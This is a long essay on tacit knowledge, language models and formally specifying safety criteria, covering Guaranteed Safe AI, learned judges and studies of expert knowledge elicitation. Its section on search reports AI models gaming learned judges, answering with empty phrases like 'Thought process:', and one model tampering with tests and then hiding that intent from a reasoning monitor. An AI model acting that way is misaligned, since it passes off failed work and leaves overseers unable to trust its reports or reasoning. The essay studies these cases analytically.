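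They gave language models a version of the Monty Hall problem, a game show puzzle, instead of this paper. One of three boxes holds a car, and the other two each hold a goat. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers a swap to box B. The contestant should accept, because box A has a one in three chance of holding the car and box B now has two in three.

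In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass, and it still advised swapping. Later versions took into account that the contestant could see the car. Collins and Thorne think the improvement came from people discussing Fraser's example in writing, or from developers correcting the model by hand. To test this with a version of the puzzle that nobody had discussed, they asked 20 models in April 2025 what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse played the game.

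All 20 models advised swapping, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. The researchers then explained the original puzzle to people and asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and set aside two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. The remaining ten all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car. Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a two in three chance of holding one, or better still ask for the goat in box C.

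The difference is striking, but the test was easier for the people. They had just heard the ordinary puzzle explained, so they had reason to suspect that the new detail mattered, while the models received the question without any introduction. The researchers also set aside a reply that said only "yes", the answer the models gave. The sample was small, and the models date from spring 2025.

Collins and Thorne cite a similar failure from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked for the probability that the cat was alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent, as if this were the usual Schrödinger's cat. Collins and Thorne call this "overshadowing", meaning that a model misses the change because so much text exists about the familiar puzzle. Overshadowing could explain the apocalypse results just as well as a lack of collective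 knowledge. Most models would probably say that a goat is useful after an apocalypse if asked directly.

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would answer correctly within a year or two, once people had discussed the new puzzle. Correct answers wouldn't confirm their explanation, because improved reasoning would also produce them. A better test would use unpublished variations. Collins tried one in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on the way into their boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This counts against their explanation, since few people are likely to have written about that version.

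Collins and Thorne's conclusion is also too broad. They write that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has written about. But Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 an AI model called Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a long-standing problem in algebra, and that a short calculation confirms it. Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and they accept that machines may contribute to sciences where everyone agrees on the procedures. This limit makes their claim more plausible, but the claim then applies mainly where experts have not yet agreed on what counts as a good answer.

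In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues asked models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not detect a system of that size. Insiders would notice both problems, but physicists have also written about both limits. The models may have known them and still followed the prompt, which asked them to write up the finding, not to check it.

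The same researchers gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. Physicists had marked the ordinary version's answers about the fine-structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics, between 6 and 10 out of 10, but they gave most of the altered version's answers 0 or 1. So the ordinary model reproduced the experts' consensus fairly well, but a few instructions were enough to override it, whereas a physicist who read the ten papers would still regard them as fringe.

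Collins and Thorne leave open whether the gap is permanent. They imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins did for 45 years, though like him it would lack a general training in physics. They also worry that a model that learned from all sorts of speech would have no equivalent of the boundaries by which expert groups decide whom to listen to. So the obstacles they describe are mainly getting access to expert conversation and selecting which speakers to learn from. In 2010 Collins thought that nobody could foresee how to make collective knowledge explicit. That may still be true even if a model acquires such knowledge, because it could learn it through conversation without having to write it down.

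### Tacit knowledge inside the machine

Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, but in a different sense from Collins's. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition, which covers rules that guide a system without being written anywhere in it.

Davies's idea lies between two simpler ones. The first is explicit knowledge. A database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has it, since a programmer can open the database and read the sentence. The second is merely behaving as if one followed a rule, which may be all that a network does when it sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule "pointy ears mean a cat", but they may fit "slitted pupils mean a cat" equally well, so the answers alone may not show which rule, if either, the network uses.

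Davies holds that a system knows a rule tacitly if a single internal mechanism produces all the answers the rule covers. Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" with "Paris". If it knows the fact tacitly, changing one component should change both answers without changing answers about the Brandenburg Gate. If it has only memorised separate sentences, changing one answer won't affect the other.

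Davies also required the inputs that a rule covers to share a feature that triggers the mechanism, and he thought neural networks could not meet this condition. A network's pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern marks the word. Budding replies that in a language model the patterns for similar phrases lie close together, which is enough for the model to treat them alike. This relaxes Davies's condition, but it seems reasonable because the condition was meant to ensure that similar inputs go through the same mechanism.

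Budding's evidence, which she calls preliminary, comes from a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a small part of the network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to most rewordings of a question about the tower's location and mostly left unrelated facts alone. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. Budding thinks it reasonable to suppose that newer models also have tacit knowledge, but her evidence comes from GPT-J.

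Chuma and colleagues describe Collins and Thorne's paper as a reply to Budding, but Collins and Thorne do not mention her, and the two positions are compatible. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so this knowledge is tacit only in the machine, where nobody can read it directly. Budding's argument shows how a learned rule could be a real part of a network's workings, but it does not show that a model has learned which papers a physicist would ignore.

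### The trained system can't tell either

Polanyi thought that research itself depended on tacit knowledge. He argued that to see a good problem, a scientist must already have some sense of the solution that he cannot state. Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that no tacit knowledge was necessary. He argued that a problem is well posed if there is a test for recognising a solution and a way of generating candidates, and that rules of thumb that people could in principle state would guide the search.

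Chuma and colleagues think systems such as AlphaProof have proved Simon right about the test and the candidates but not about the rules of thumb. AlphaProof learned in training which steps look promising, and nobody can state what it learned as a set of rules. They conclude that the exact test has only moved the tacit part from the mathematician into the network. That seems right if "tacit" means that nobody has a short description of the skill.

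Cheng claims that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a language model from fully explaining itself. But the theorem concerns what a formal system can prove, and a program can print a complete copy of its own code, though people could not understand such a copy of a language model. Researchers can sometimes find a meaningful part of a model, as Meng and colleagues seem to have done for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but one fact is a small piece of what a model has learned.

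*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as encoding implicit rules and cultural nuances while their internal workings remain largely opaque. Models can produce explanations in ordinary language and may help experts put their own knowledge into words. But a model's explanation of its own answer may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

The "lovely irony" that Autor described in 2014 therefore still largely holds. By sorting 70,000 photographs, Anna's friends may be able to train a program to recognise her almost as well as they do, but they can't get a written rule from it, just as they can't write down their own.

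## Why does formal verification still need the criterion in writing?

Anna's friends can train a program to recognise her using only their judgements of which pictures show her. To verify the program formally, somebody has to write a formula for Q, the condition that holds for pictures of Anna and no others.

The friends' verdicts settle Q only for the 70,000 photographs in their pile. There are 256^10,000 possible grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so the verdicts leave Q open for nearly all of them. "For these 70,000 photographs, give the answer in the list" is a formal specification, and a verifier could check a program against it by running the program 70,000 times. But a program that stores the list and answers "no" to every other picture would pass.

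### A low average error and a proof about every case

Learning extends to photographs outside the list, but without certainty about any single one. Its guarantee limits only the average error, so a 1 per cent limit allows 10,000 mistakes in a million new photographs, and nobody knows in advance which photographs they will affect.

Testing a finished system gives a similar assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes proofs about AI systems, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. It concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads. That is a little too strong, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still pass such a test 37 per cent of the time. It would take about three million faultless miles to be 95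 per cent confident of the claim. The conclusion also no longer follows if conditions change, for example if other drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way and start to cut in front of them.

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including pictures of Anna's twin, passport photographs and pictures that somebody has made to fool the program. But the proof holds only for the formal specification and the world model as people wrote them, with the gaps they left.

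A proof that a system is unlikely to fail still requires a formula for what counts as failure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proven upper limit on the probability that a system violates its specification, as well as a proof that it never does. But to prove that a program violates Q less than once in a million times, someone still has to write Q. Without a written Q, verdicts on individual cases can only support an estimate from a sample.

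People have therefore looked for things to prove about learned programs that don't require a definition of what the program is supposed to recognise.

### Comparing the program's answers with each other

One idea is to leave open what the right answer is and require the program to give the same answer to nearly identical inputs. Researchers became interested in this after finding that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier change its mind. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, state the requirement like this:

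for every x, if d(x\*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x\*) = f(x).

Here f is the program, x\* is a chosen photograph, d(x\*, x) is the distance between it and a picture x, and ε is the largest distance allowed. If d is the biggest change in any single pixel and ε is two levels of brightness, each pixel can take five values. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels then has 5^10,000 permitted versions, a number with nearly 7,000 digits. A proof can cover all of these versions, which are too many to test one by one. This property is called local robustness because it concerns only inputs near x\*.

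The proof extends one answer to a vast number of pictures, but they all look the same to a person. A photograph of Anna with her head turned lies far outside the range. A copy of the original shifted sideways by one pixel may also lie far outside it, because a pixel at the edge of her hair can go from dark to light. The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the program fails to recognise Anna in x\*, robustness guarantees that it will fail on all the nearby versions too.

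Demanding robustness around every possible picture, not just around x\*, would force the program to give every picture the same answer. Any picture can be turned into any other in at most 128 steps that each change every pixel by at most two levels, because no pixel has to move by more than 255 levels. If no step may change the answer, a picture of Anna and a picture of a bus must get the same answer. To avoid this, someone would have to limit the requirement to pictures that really occur, or say where the boundary between Anna and other things may run, and nobody has a formula for either.

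In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues collect other requirements that compare a program's answers with each other. A lender may require that an applicant with a higher income is never worse off, all else being equal. Fairness can mean that changing only an applicant's sex or race never changes the decision. People can write these conditions exactly, and they are worth proving because a violation is a real fault. But a program that refuses every loan satisfies both. Seshia and colleagues think that robustness on its own is not enough either, partly because some mistakes matter more than others. A self-driving car that mistakes a van for a lorry will usually still brake, but it may not if it mistakes a child for a shadow.

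### Proving agreement with a learned judge

Xie and colleagues wanted to prove something closer to what people care about. Their example is a network that steers a car from camera pictures and has to slow down whenever a stop sign comes into view. They point out that a formula for "contains a stop sign" would have to capture the position, shape and angle of every possible sign in terms of pixels, and that anyone who had such a formula wouldn't need machine learning in the first place. So they train a second network, g, to detect stop signs, and use it inside the formula:

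for every picture x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

They call g a specification network. It is a learned judge in the sense that its outputs are used in place of a written criterion. They suggest that companies could share such networks, or that a regulator or testing body such as Germany's TÜV could issue them as references.

To check the property, a program turns both networks into one long formula and searches for a picture for which the property fails. Each unit ("neuron") in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose we want to prove that a neuron with the output max(0, 2x − 1) never outputs more than 1 when x is between 0 and 1. If 2x − 1 is zero or less, the output is 0. If 2x − 1 is positive, the output exceeds 1 only when x is greater than 1, which is outside the range. These two cases prove the property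 for infinitely many values of x. The number of cases can double with each neuron, so the verifier has to rule out large groups of them at once.

The networks in the experiment were tiny for this reason. For the traffic signs, Xie and colleagues shrank the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels and used networks with 36 hidden neurons and about 4,000 adjustable parameters, which they verified against judges with 15 hidden neurons. The verifier proved that all of these networks satisfied the formula: whenever the judge recognised a certain sign, the network classified the picture as that sign. On handwritten digits, it found a counterexample for every network except one, on which it ran out of time.

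The successful proofs establish that f agrees with the judge, g. Suppose g misses 1 per cent of real stop signs. The proof then shows that f brakes for the other 99 per cent, so f misses at most 1 per cent. This bound is useful, but the 1 per cent can only come from testing g on a sample of real signs. Although the proof covers every possible picture, the bound it gives for real signs is no better than g's average error. For the proof to hold, f must also brake for every red balloon that g misclassifies as a sign.

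A bad judge can even make the proof easier. If g never outputs "yes", the condition never applies and every steering network passes, including one that always accelerates. Xie and colleagues think that their traffic-sign networks satisfied the property because the pictures had low resolution. They may be right, but a judge that seldom outputs "yes" would help to produce the same result, and the verifier would accept the proof in either case.

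They advise training the judge on different data than the network it checks, and preferably giving it a different design, to avoid systematic errors. This helps because two networks trained on the same horse pictures might both rely on the watermark, but not if all the available pictures share a flaw.

Xie and colleagues also used a learned network to decide which inputs the verifier should consider. A verifier that searches every possible input tends to find counterexamples that look like random noise, which no camera would record. They trained a network to compress and rebuild typical pictures, and excluded any picture that it rebuilt badly. With this filter, the counterexamples looked like real digits, which makes them much more useful for repairing a network. But the filter is also learned, so if it wrongly excludes a normal picture, the proof doesn't cover that picture.

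### What happens when a system searches

A judge that makes occasional mistakes may be good enough as long as nothing goes looking for them. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad outputs, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it catches all of n bad outputs is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^n.

If a judge has a 1 per cent chance of passing each bad output, independently of the others, the chance that it passes at least one is 63 per cent for 100 bad outputs and 99 per cent for 500. Reducing the pass rate to one in a thousand raises the number of attempts needed for a 99 per cent chance from about 460 to about 4,600, which a computer may complete in minutes.

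This matters even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a task is so hard that only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a judge accepts every good attempt and 1 per cent of bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts the good one and about 100 bad ones, so about 99 per cent of what it accepts is bad. If nine attempts in ten succeed, only about one in 900 of the outputs the same judge accepts is bad. So testing a judge on easy tasks gives a poor idea of how it will do on hard ones.

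The assumption of independence is doubtful. A judge will probably give the same verdict on 500 slight variations of one bad output, so the search would have made far fewer than 500 independent attempts. On the other hand, training adjusts the system in whatever direction the judge scores higher, and once it finds a trick that works, the system can use it every time.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this by training judges to imitate a larger model that played the part of the human raters, and then optimising language models against the judges. The judges' scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges and more training data delayed the decline. The researchers could measure the gap between the two scores exactly, though the "true" criterion was itself a learned model.

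In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a more drastic case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a language model to solve problems, with another language model comparing its answers to the correct ones. The trained model's answers shrank to phrases such as "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, and the judge marked them as correct. Several well-known models made the same mistake when tested as judges, and some accepted a lone colon as an answer. The judge was given the correct answer each time, so the criterion was about as easy to apply as a criterion can be. Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge on examples of such answers, and it almost stopped accepting them.

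OpenAI reported another case in the same year, in which a model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the tests, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to do so. A second model read the reasoning and caught most of the cheating. When the researchers penalised the first model for the reasoning that the second one flagged, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and the second model then missed most of the cases.

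These are results about language models and their training, and they don't give a rate that would apply to a judge of stop signs.

Search also finds gaps in written criteria, as the empty list showed for sorting. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable system is optimising against it. But a gap in a formula is easier to deal with than a gap in a network used as a judge. People can read the formula, and adding a condition closes the gap for every input, whereas retraining the network on one trick doesn't prove that the trick has stopped working.

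They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep the lean below 30 degrees", so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. A system told to "lean as little as possible" would always have a little more to gain, and might end up refusing to take corners.

### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues think it is "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. They suggest leaving the network without one and specifying the system it belongs to. The purpose of an automatic emergency brake, for instance, is to keep the car away from obstacles:

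at all times, if the car is moving, its distance from every obstacle is more than Δ,

where Δ is a safe minimum such as one metre. This formula mentions neither pixels nor what a pedestrian looks like. It is also much closer to what people want from the brake than any statement about pictures.

A proof that a car brakes in time for a pedestrian needs a written model of the world. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard the moment an obstacle appears. No program can satisfy the formula if someone steps out five metres ahead, so the model has to assume that nobody does. Someone also has to state which pictures the camera may take when a pedestrian is there, which is nearly the same problem as defining what a pedestrian looks like. Seshia and colleagues call the step from a scene to its picture "rendering", and describe the work on it as very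 preliminary. They derived conditions on the network's pictures from the braking requirement, but regarded these as a guide to where failures might be, not as a specification of the network.

An engineer can get round this by writing the network's performance into the model as an assumption, for example "the detector reports every obstacle at least 30 metres away". The rest of the proof then concerns speeds, distances and brakes, which people know how to describe. People can test the assumption about the detector. The tests still produce only an average, but it is clear exactly what the proof assumes, and the car can carry a second sensor, such as radar, to watch for cases where the assumption fails.

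### Where could specifications come from?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a safety specification on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 0 there is no specification. Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and level 2 uses a rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets. Level 3 uses hand-written formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to state. At level 4, people write the overall rule in logic and leave some of its terms, such as "stop sign", to neural networks, as Xie and colleagues did. Level 5 uses parts that AI systems have written and people have checked. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand, and level 7 is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".

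Dalrymple and colleagues treat learning from data as a possible source but are sceptical of the current methods. Their main worry is that behaviour doesn't determine what someone wants. Suppose a man always walks to work through the park, which is both the shortest route and the shadiest. Years of watching him won't show which of the two he cares about, and a robot guide that guesses wrong will choose the wrong route for him in a town where the shortest route isn't the shadiest. They add that many of the methods give poor results if their assumptions about people are slightly off, and that people usually cannot read the learned result. The last point matters most for a proof, because a specification that people can't read loses the advantage a formula has over a judge.

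Another approach is to replace the judgement with a simpler condition that is stricter than necessary but easy to write. A computer can't easily prove that the person at the keyboard is Anna, but it can prove that nobody gets in without the right password. Dalrymple and colleagues list building such a computer among the tasks that need no complicated specification, along with hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. However, Anna can't log in if she forgets her password, and a thief who has it can.

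They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Such cases suit people whose knowledge is tacit. A baker who can't state a standard can still say which of two loaves is acceptable, and each answer rules out one of the specifications. The remaining one may still be wrong in cases nobody compared.

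Dalrymple and colleagues list possible applications with specifications that are still goals in English, and turning these into formulas is an unsolved problem. A household robot, for example, is to carry out various tasks while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and a medical system is to diagnose diseases precisely. They admit that "harm" has borderline cases on which people disagree, and that specifying a chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the problem isn't peculiar to theirs. Any method that trains a system towards a goal does need such a statement, but a trained system can be useful even when the statement is rough, while a proof from a rough statement can mislead people who take it for a guarantee of safety.

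### The critics and their answers

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, responded to the objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered the most substantive critiques to be one by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson's main objection concerns the world model. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the best we can hope for is proofs about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. When engineers used formal methods on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, they proved that the software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

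Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts the temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct if the real temperature is 20, and it is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 won't melt. The skill is in choosing where to be vague, so that the model includes everything that might really happen. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a simpler backup system when the readings contradict the predictions.

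The guarantee also weakens as the plan gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. Ammann thinks short periods are enough in many cases, because the system can keep renewing the proof and switch to the backup if it fails to find a new one. That works for a power station that can shut down safely, but less well for an aeroplane in flight unless the backup can land it.

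Dickson also associated the approach with the hope of guaranteeing failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not rely on this, since the specification may include probabilities of harm. That seems a fair correction of Dickson's account of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, though some other advocates of provable safety have made stronger claims.

The critics pressed hardest on biology. Proposals for provable safety include machines that make DNA to order but can't make anything dangerous. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the whole body. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that we don't know what all human DNA is. Ammann proposes proving something weaker. Since a virus has to get into human cells, she argues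 it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of those cells, and refuse to make any that could let the virus in. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

Her condition is much easier to write than "harmless", but it only covers the harm it describes. A DNA sequence that codes for a poison can be deadly without being part of any virus, and a virus that kills wheat can cause a famine without entering a human cell. Somebody would have to think of each of these harms and write a separate condition for it. Biologists would also have to be able to predict which proteins bind to each other in every case, not just on average.

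Ammann argues that the specification doesn't need to be a complete account of what people want. It only has to state which conditions a system must avoid in a particular setting, such as a grid frequency outside certain limits. She adds that people can inspect a written specification, whereas it is hard to trace how the principles trained into a chatbot affect its behaviour. But she accepts an important part of the objection. She thinks natural language is too open a domain to specify safety in, so she doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots. She considers it better suited to electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that science understands well.

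That concession leaves a gap in the case for the approach. Ammann says it is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation. The post's partial answer is to avoid needing one. If a verifier accepts only solutions that are both correct and provably the only correct solution, a system can only give that solution or decline, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. But this works only for problems with a formal criterion and a single right answer, which excludes tasks such as writing a persuasive letter. The commenter asked how much of the economy's useful work meets those conditions.

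### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up and at first directed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In the original plan, ARIA would fund tools for writing and checking world models and specifications with help from AI assistants, and a separate part of the programme would develop the machine learning. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the aim in the early 2024 thesis was to show that the most advanced AI could bring real economic benefits in business and in safety-critical areas.

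The programme has since narrowed its applications. Late in 2025 it shifted its effort from the machine learning part to the tools. ARIA (2025) explained that systems such as power grids and air traffic control now depend on the internet, that AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks available to more people, and that an American military research programme had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully more secure. ARIA also wanted results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann the programme's director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The agency has opened a call for proposals, from which it expects to fund a small number of projects.

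ARIA's stated reasons for the change are speed and the threat of cyberattacks, not that specifications for the wider world are out of reach. But the change does move the programme to an area where people can write many of the criteria. For example, programmers agree on the condition "The program never reads memory that doesn't belong to it", which applies to almost any program and will mean the same next year as it does today.

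## What do experts leave out when asked to state their criteria?

A verifier needs a written criterion, and the obvious way to get one is to ask people who already judge well. Engineers first tried this on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems from rules that specialists stated.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford, chose antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred rules that doctors helped write. One rule was roughly that if the patient has a certain kind of blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then the bacteria are likely to be *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.7.

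The method could work well. In 1979 eight specialists rated the treatments that MYCIN and several doctors had proposed for ten meningitis cases, without knowing who had proposed each one. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty members. Doctors could evidently put much of this skill into words.

Interviewing experts to extract their rules was slow. A common estimate was that a day of interviews produced two to five usable rules, so 500 rules would take 100 to 250 days. Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford built several expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the whole field. According to *Expert Cognition Dashboard* (2026), the psychologist Robert Hoffman explained in 1987 that experts may be unable to put into words the cues and distinctions that guide their decisions.

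Practice itself seems to cause experts to leave some things out. *BC Protocol* (2026), which proposes drawing out experts' reasoning through a dialogue between two of them, attributes the omissions to an "expert blind spot", in which steps that a beginner works through one by one merge into a single act of recognition and the expert can then report only the conclusion. The term comes from a 2003 study by Nathan and Petrosino, whose finding was narrower. Trainee teachers who knew the most mathematics were more likely to misjudge which algebra problems pupils would find hard. The study is therefore better evidence that experts misjudge what others need to hear than that they cannot say it.

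### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Surgeons have to describe their procedures to trainees, so researchers can compare these descriptions with a fuller account. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note that experts in many fields often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. Cognitive task analysis, a kind of structured interview, is meant to recover this information. The interviewer takes the expert through the task and asks at each point what they noticed, what the alternatives were and what would have changed the decision.

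*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured what surgeons leave out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching it, then interviewed them and three others. From the interviews they compiled 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. While teaching, the three surgeons had left out on average 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In the interviews, the surgeons described 44 per cent of the items unprompted and 66 per cent after prompting.

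Three surgeons are a small sample, and a teacher who is demonstrating an operation has less need to describe it. Every item on the list also came from something a surgeon had said, so the study shows how much one surgeon omits compared with what several can say under questioning. Collins calls this kind of omitted but statable knowledge relational tacit knowledge. If the operation also depends on something that no surgeon can put into words, the study did not count it as missing.

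The result is fairly encouraging for someone who wants a written criterion, because asking the surgeons questions recovered a lot of what they had left out. Asking more than one expert also seems worthwhile, since each surgeon missed about a third even with prompting.

### A rule for sexing chicks

Asking experts how they sex day-old chicks seems unlikely to reveal their criteria. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that in many cases experts claim to have no idea how they decide. Egg producers have no use for males, so they want to sort the chicks before spending money on feed. A sexer squeezes the chick to expose a bump about the size of a pinhead and looks at it for roughly half a second.

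The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to tell male chicks from female ones in a set of published photographs of the bumps that distinguish them. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe how they visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male's bump bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or hollow. Carlson agreed with their sketch of this difference.

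They then tested the rule on students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. These novices sorted 18 photographs, half of them of males, and got 60.5 per cent right, a little better than guessing. Half the group spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on where to look and which shapes to look for. They then sorted the photographs again in a different order and got 84 per cent right. The other half, who saw no instructions, went from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on the same photographs.

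After the instructions, the novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the photographs' difficulty for novices and for professionals rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

A minute's reading did not make the novices as good as working professionals. The photographs showed many rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle live chicks, whose bumps they can squeeze to bring out the shape. The five professionals reported about 99.4 per cent accuracy at work. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the instructed novices reached about 90 per cent. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer had to be right 97.2 per cent of the time to break even, and at 90 per cent would have lost an average of 2.6 cents per chick.

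The remaining accuracy seems to come from experience with rare types, which took the professionals two to six years to acquire. One of them thought there were 45 types of each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of the rare types would speed up this learning too.

The skill is mainly somatic tacit knowledge, since it depends on what the eye picks out. Collins held that science could in principle describe such knowledge, and here a short description covered most of it. Part of it had never been very tacit, since some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. Thornton, however, reported that learners often start from diagrams, so schools may have differed.

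Unlike many other experiments, this one had answers that could be checked independently of anyone's opinion, because a chick's sex can be confirmed by cutting the bird open or waiting a month for the comb to grow. The researchers could therefore test their own rule as well as the experts. A loaf of bread can be checked only against the judgment of the people whose standard is in question.

### Steps drawn from 320 tutoring conversations

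Biederman and Shiffrar got their rule by watching an expert as well as asking him. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a language model for the observation, studying how a maths tutor should reply when a young pupil makes a mistake.

Their material came from a 2024 project by Rose Wang and colleagues, which had collected 700 short online exchanges between tutors and primary school children, each ending in a mistake. Experienced teachers had written how they would have replied. Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed the results into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind it from another list.

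Cho and colleagues showed GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges, each with the novice tutor's original reply and the expert's, and asked it to describe the experts' thinking as a series of steps. A typical answer had eight steps, of which the second was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, the fourth to ask probing questions and the last to end with encouragement. For comparison, they also had the model write steps without seeing any exchanges, and write at most three steps from the exchanges, to match the interview version.

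In the first study, GPT-4o replied to pupils' mistakes in 122 new exchanges, following one set of steps or none. In the second, which the researchers registered in advance, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one set of steps or none, then replied to five mistakes each. In both studies GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first it also scored how human they sounded.

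| Guidance | Model's gain over no guidance (points) | Novices' shortfall against experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with four experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps the model wrote without seeing exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps the model drew from 320 exchanges | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| The same, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The steps drawn from the exchanges did best in both studies, beating the interview steps by about 0.25 points when the model used them and by about 0.52 when novices did. The study detected no difference in scores between the novices who had them and the experts, though the margin of error on the novices' shortfall was about 0.7 points either way. Cho and colleagues conclude that the results reaffirm Polanyi's paradox, because the experts' behaviour contained more than they had managed to say.

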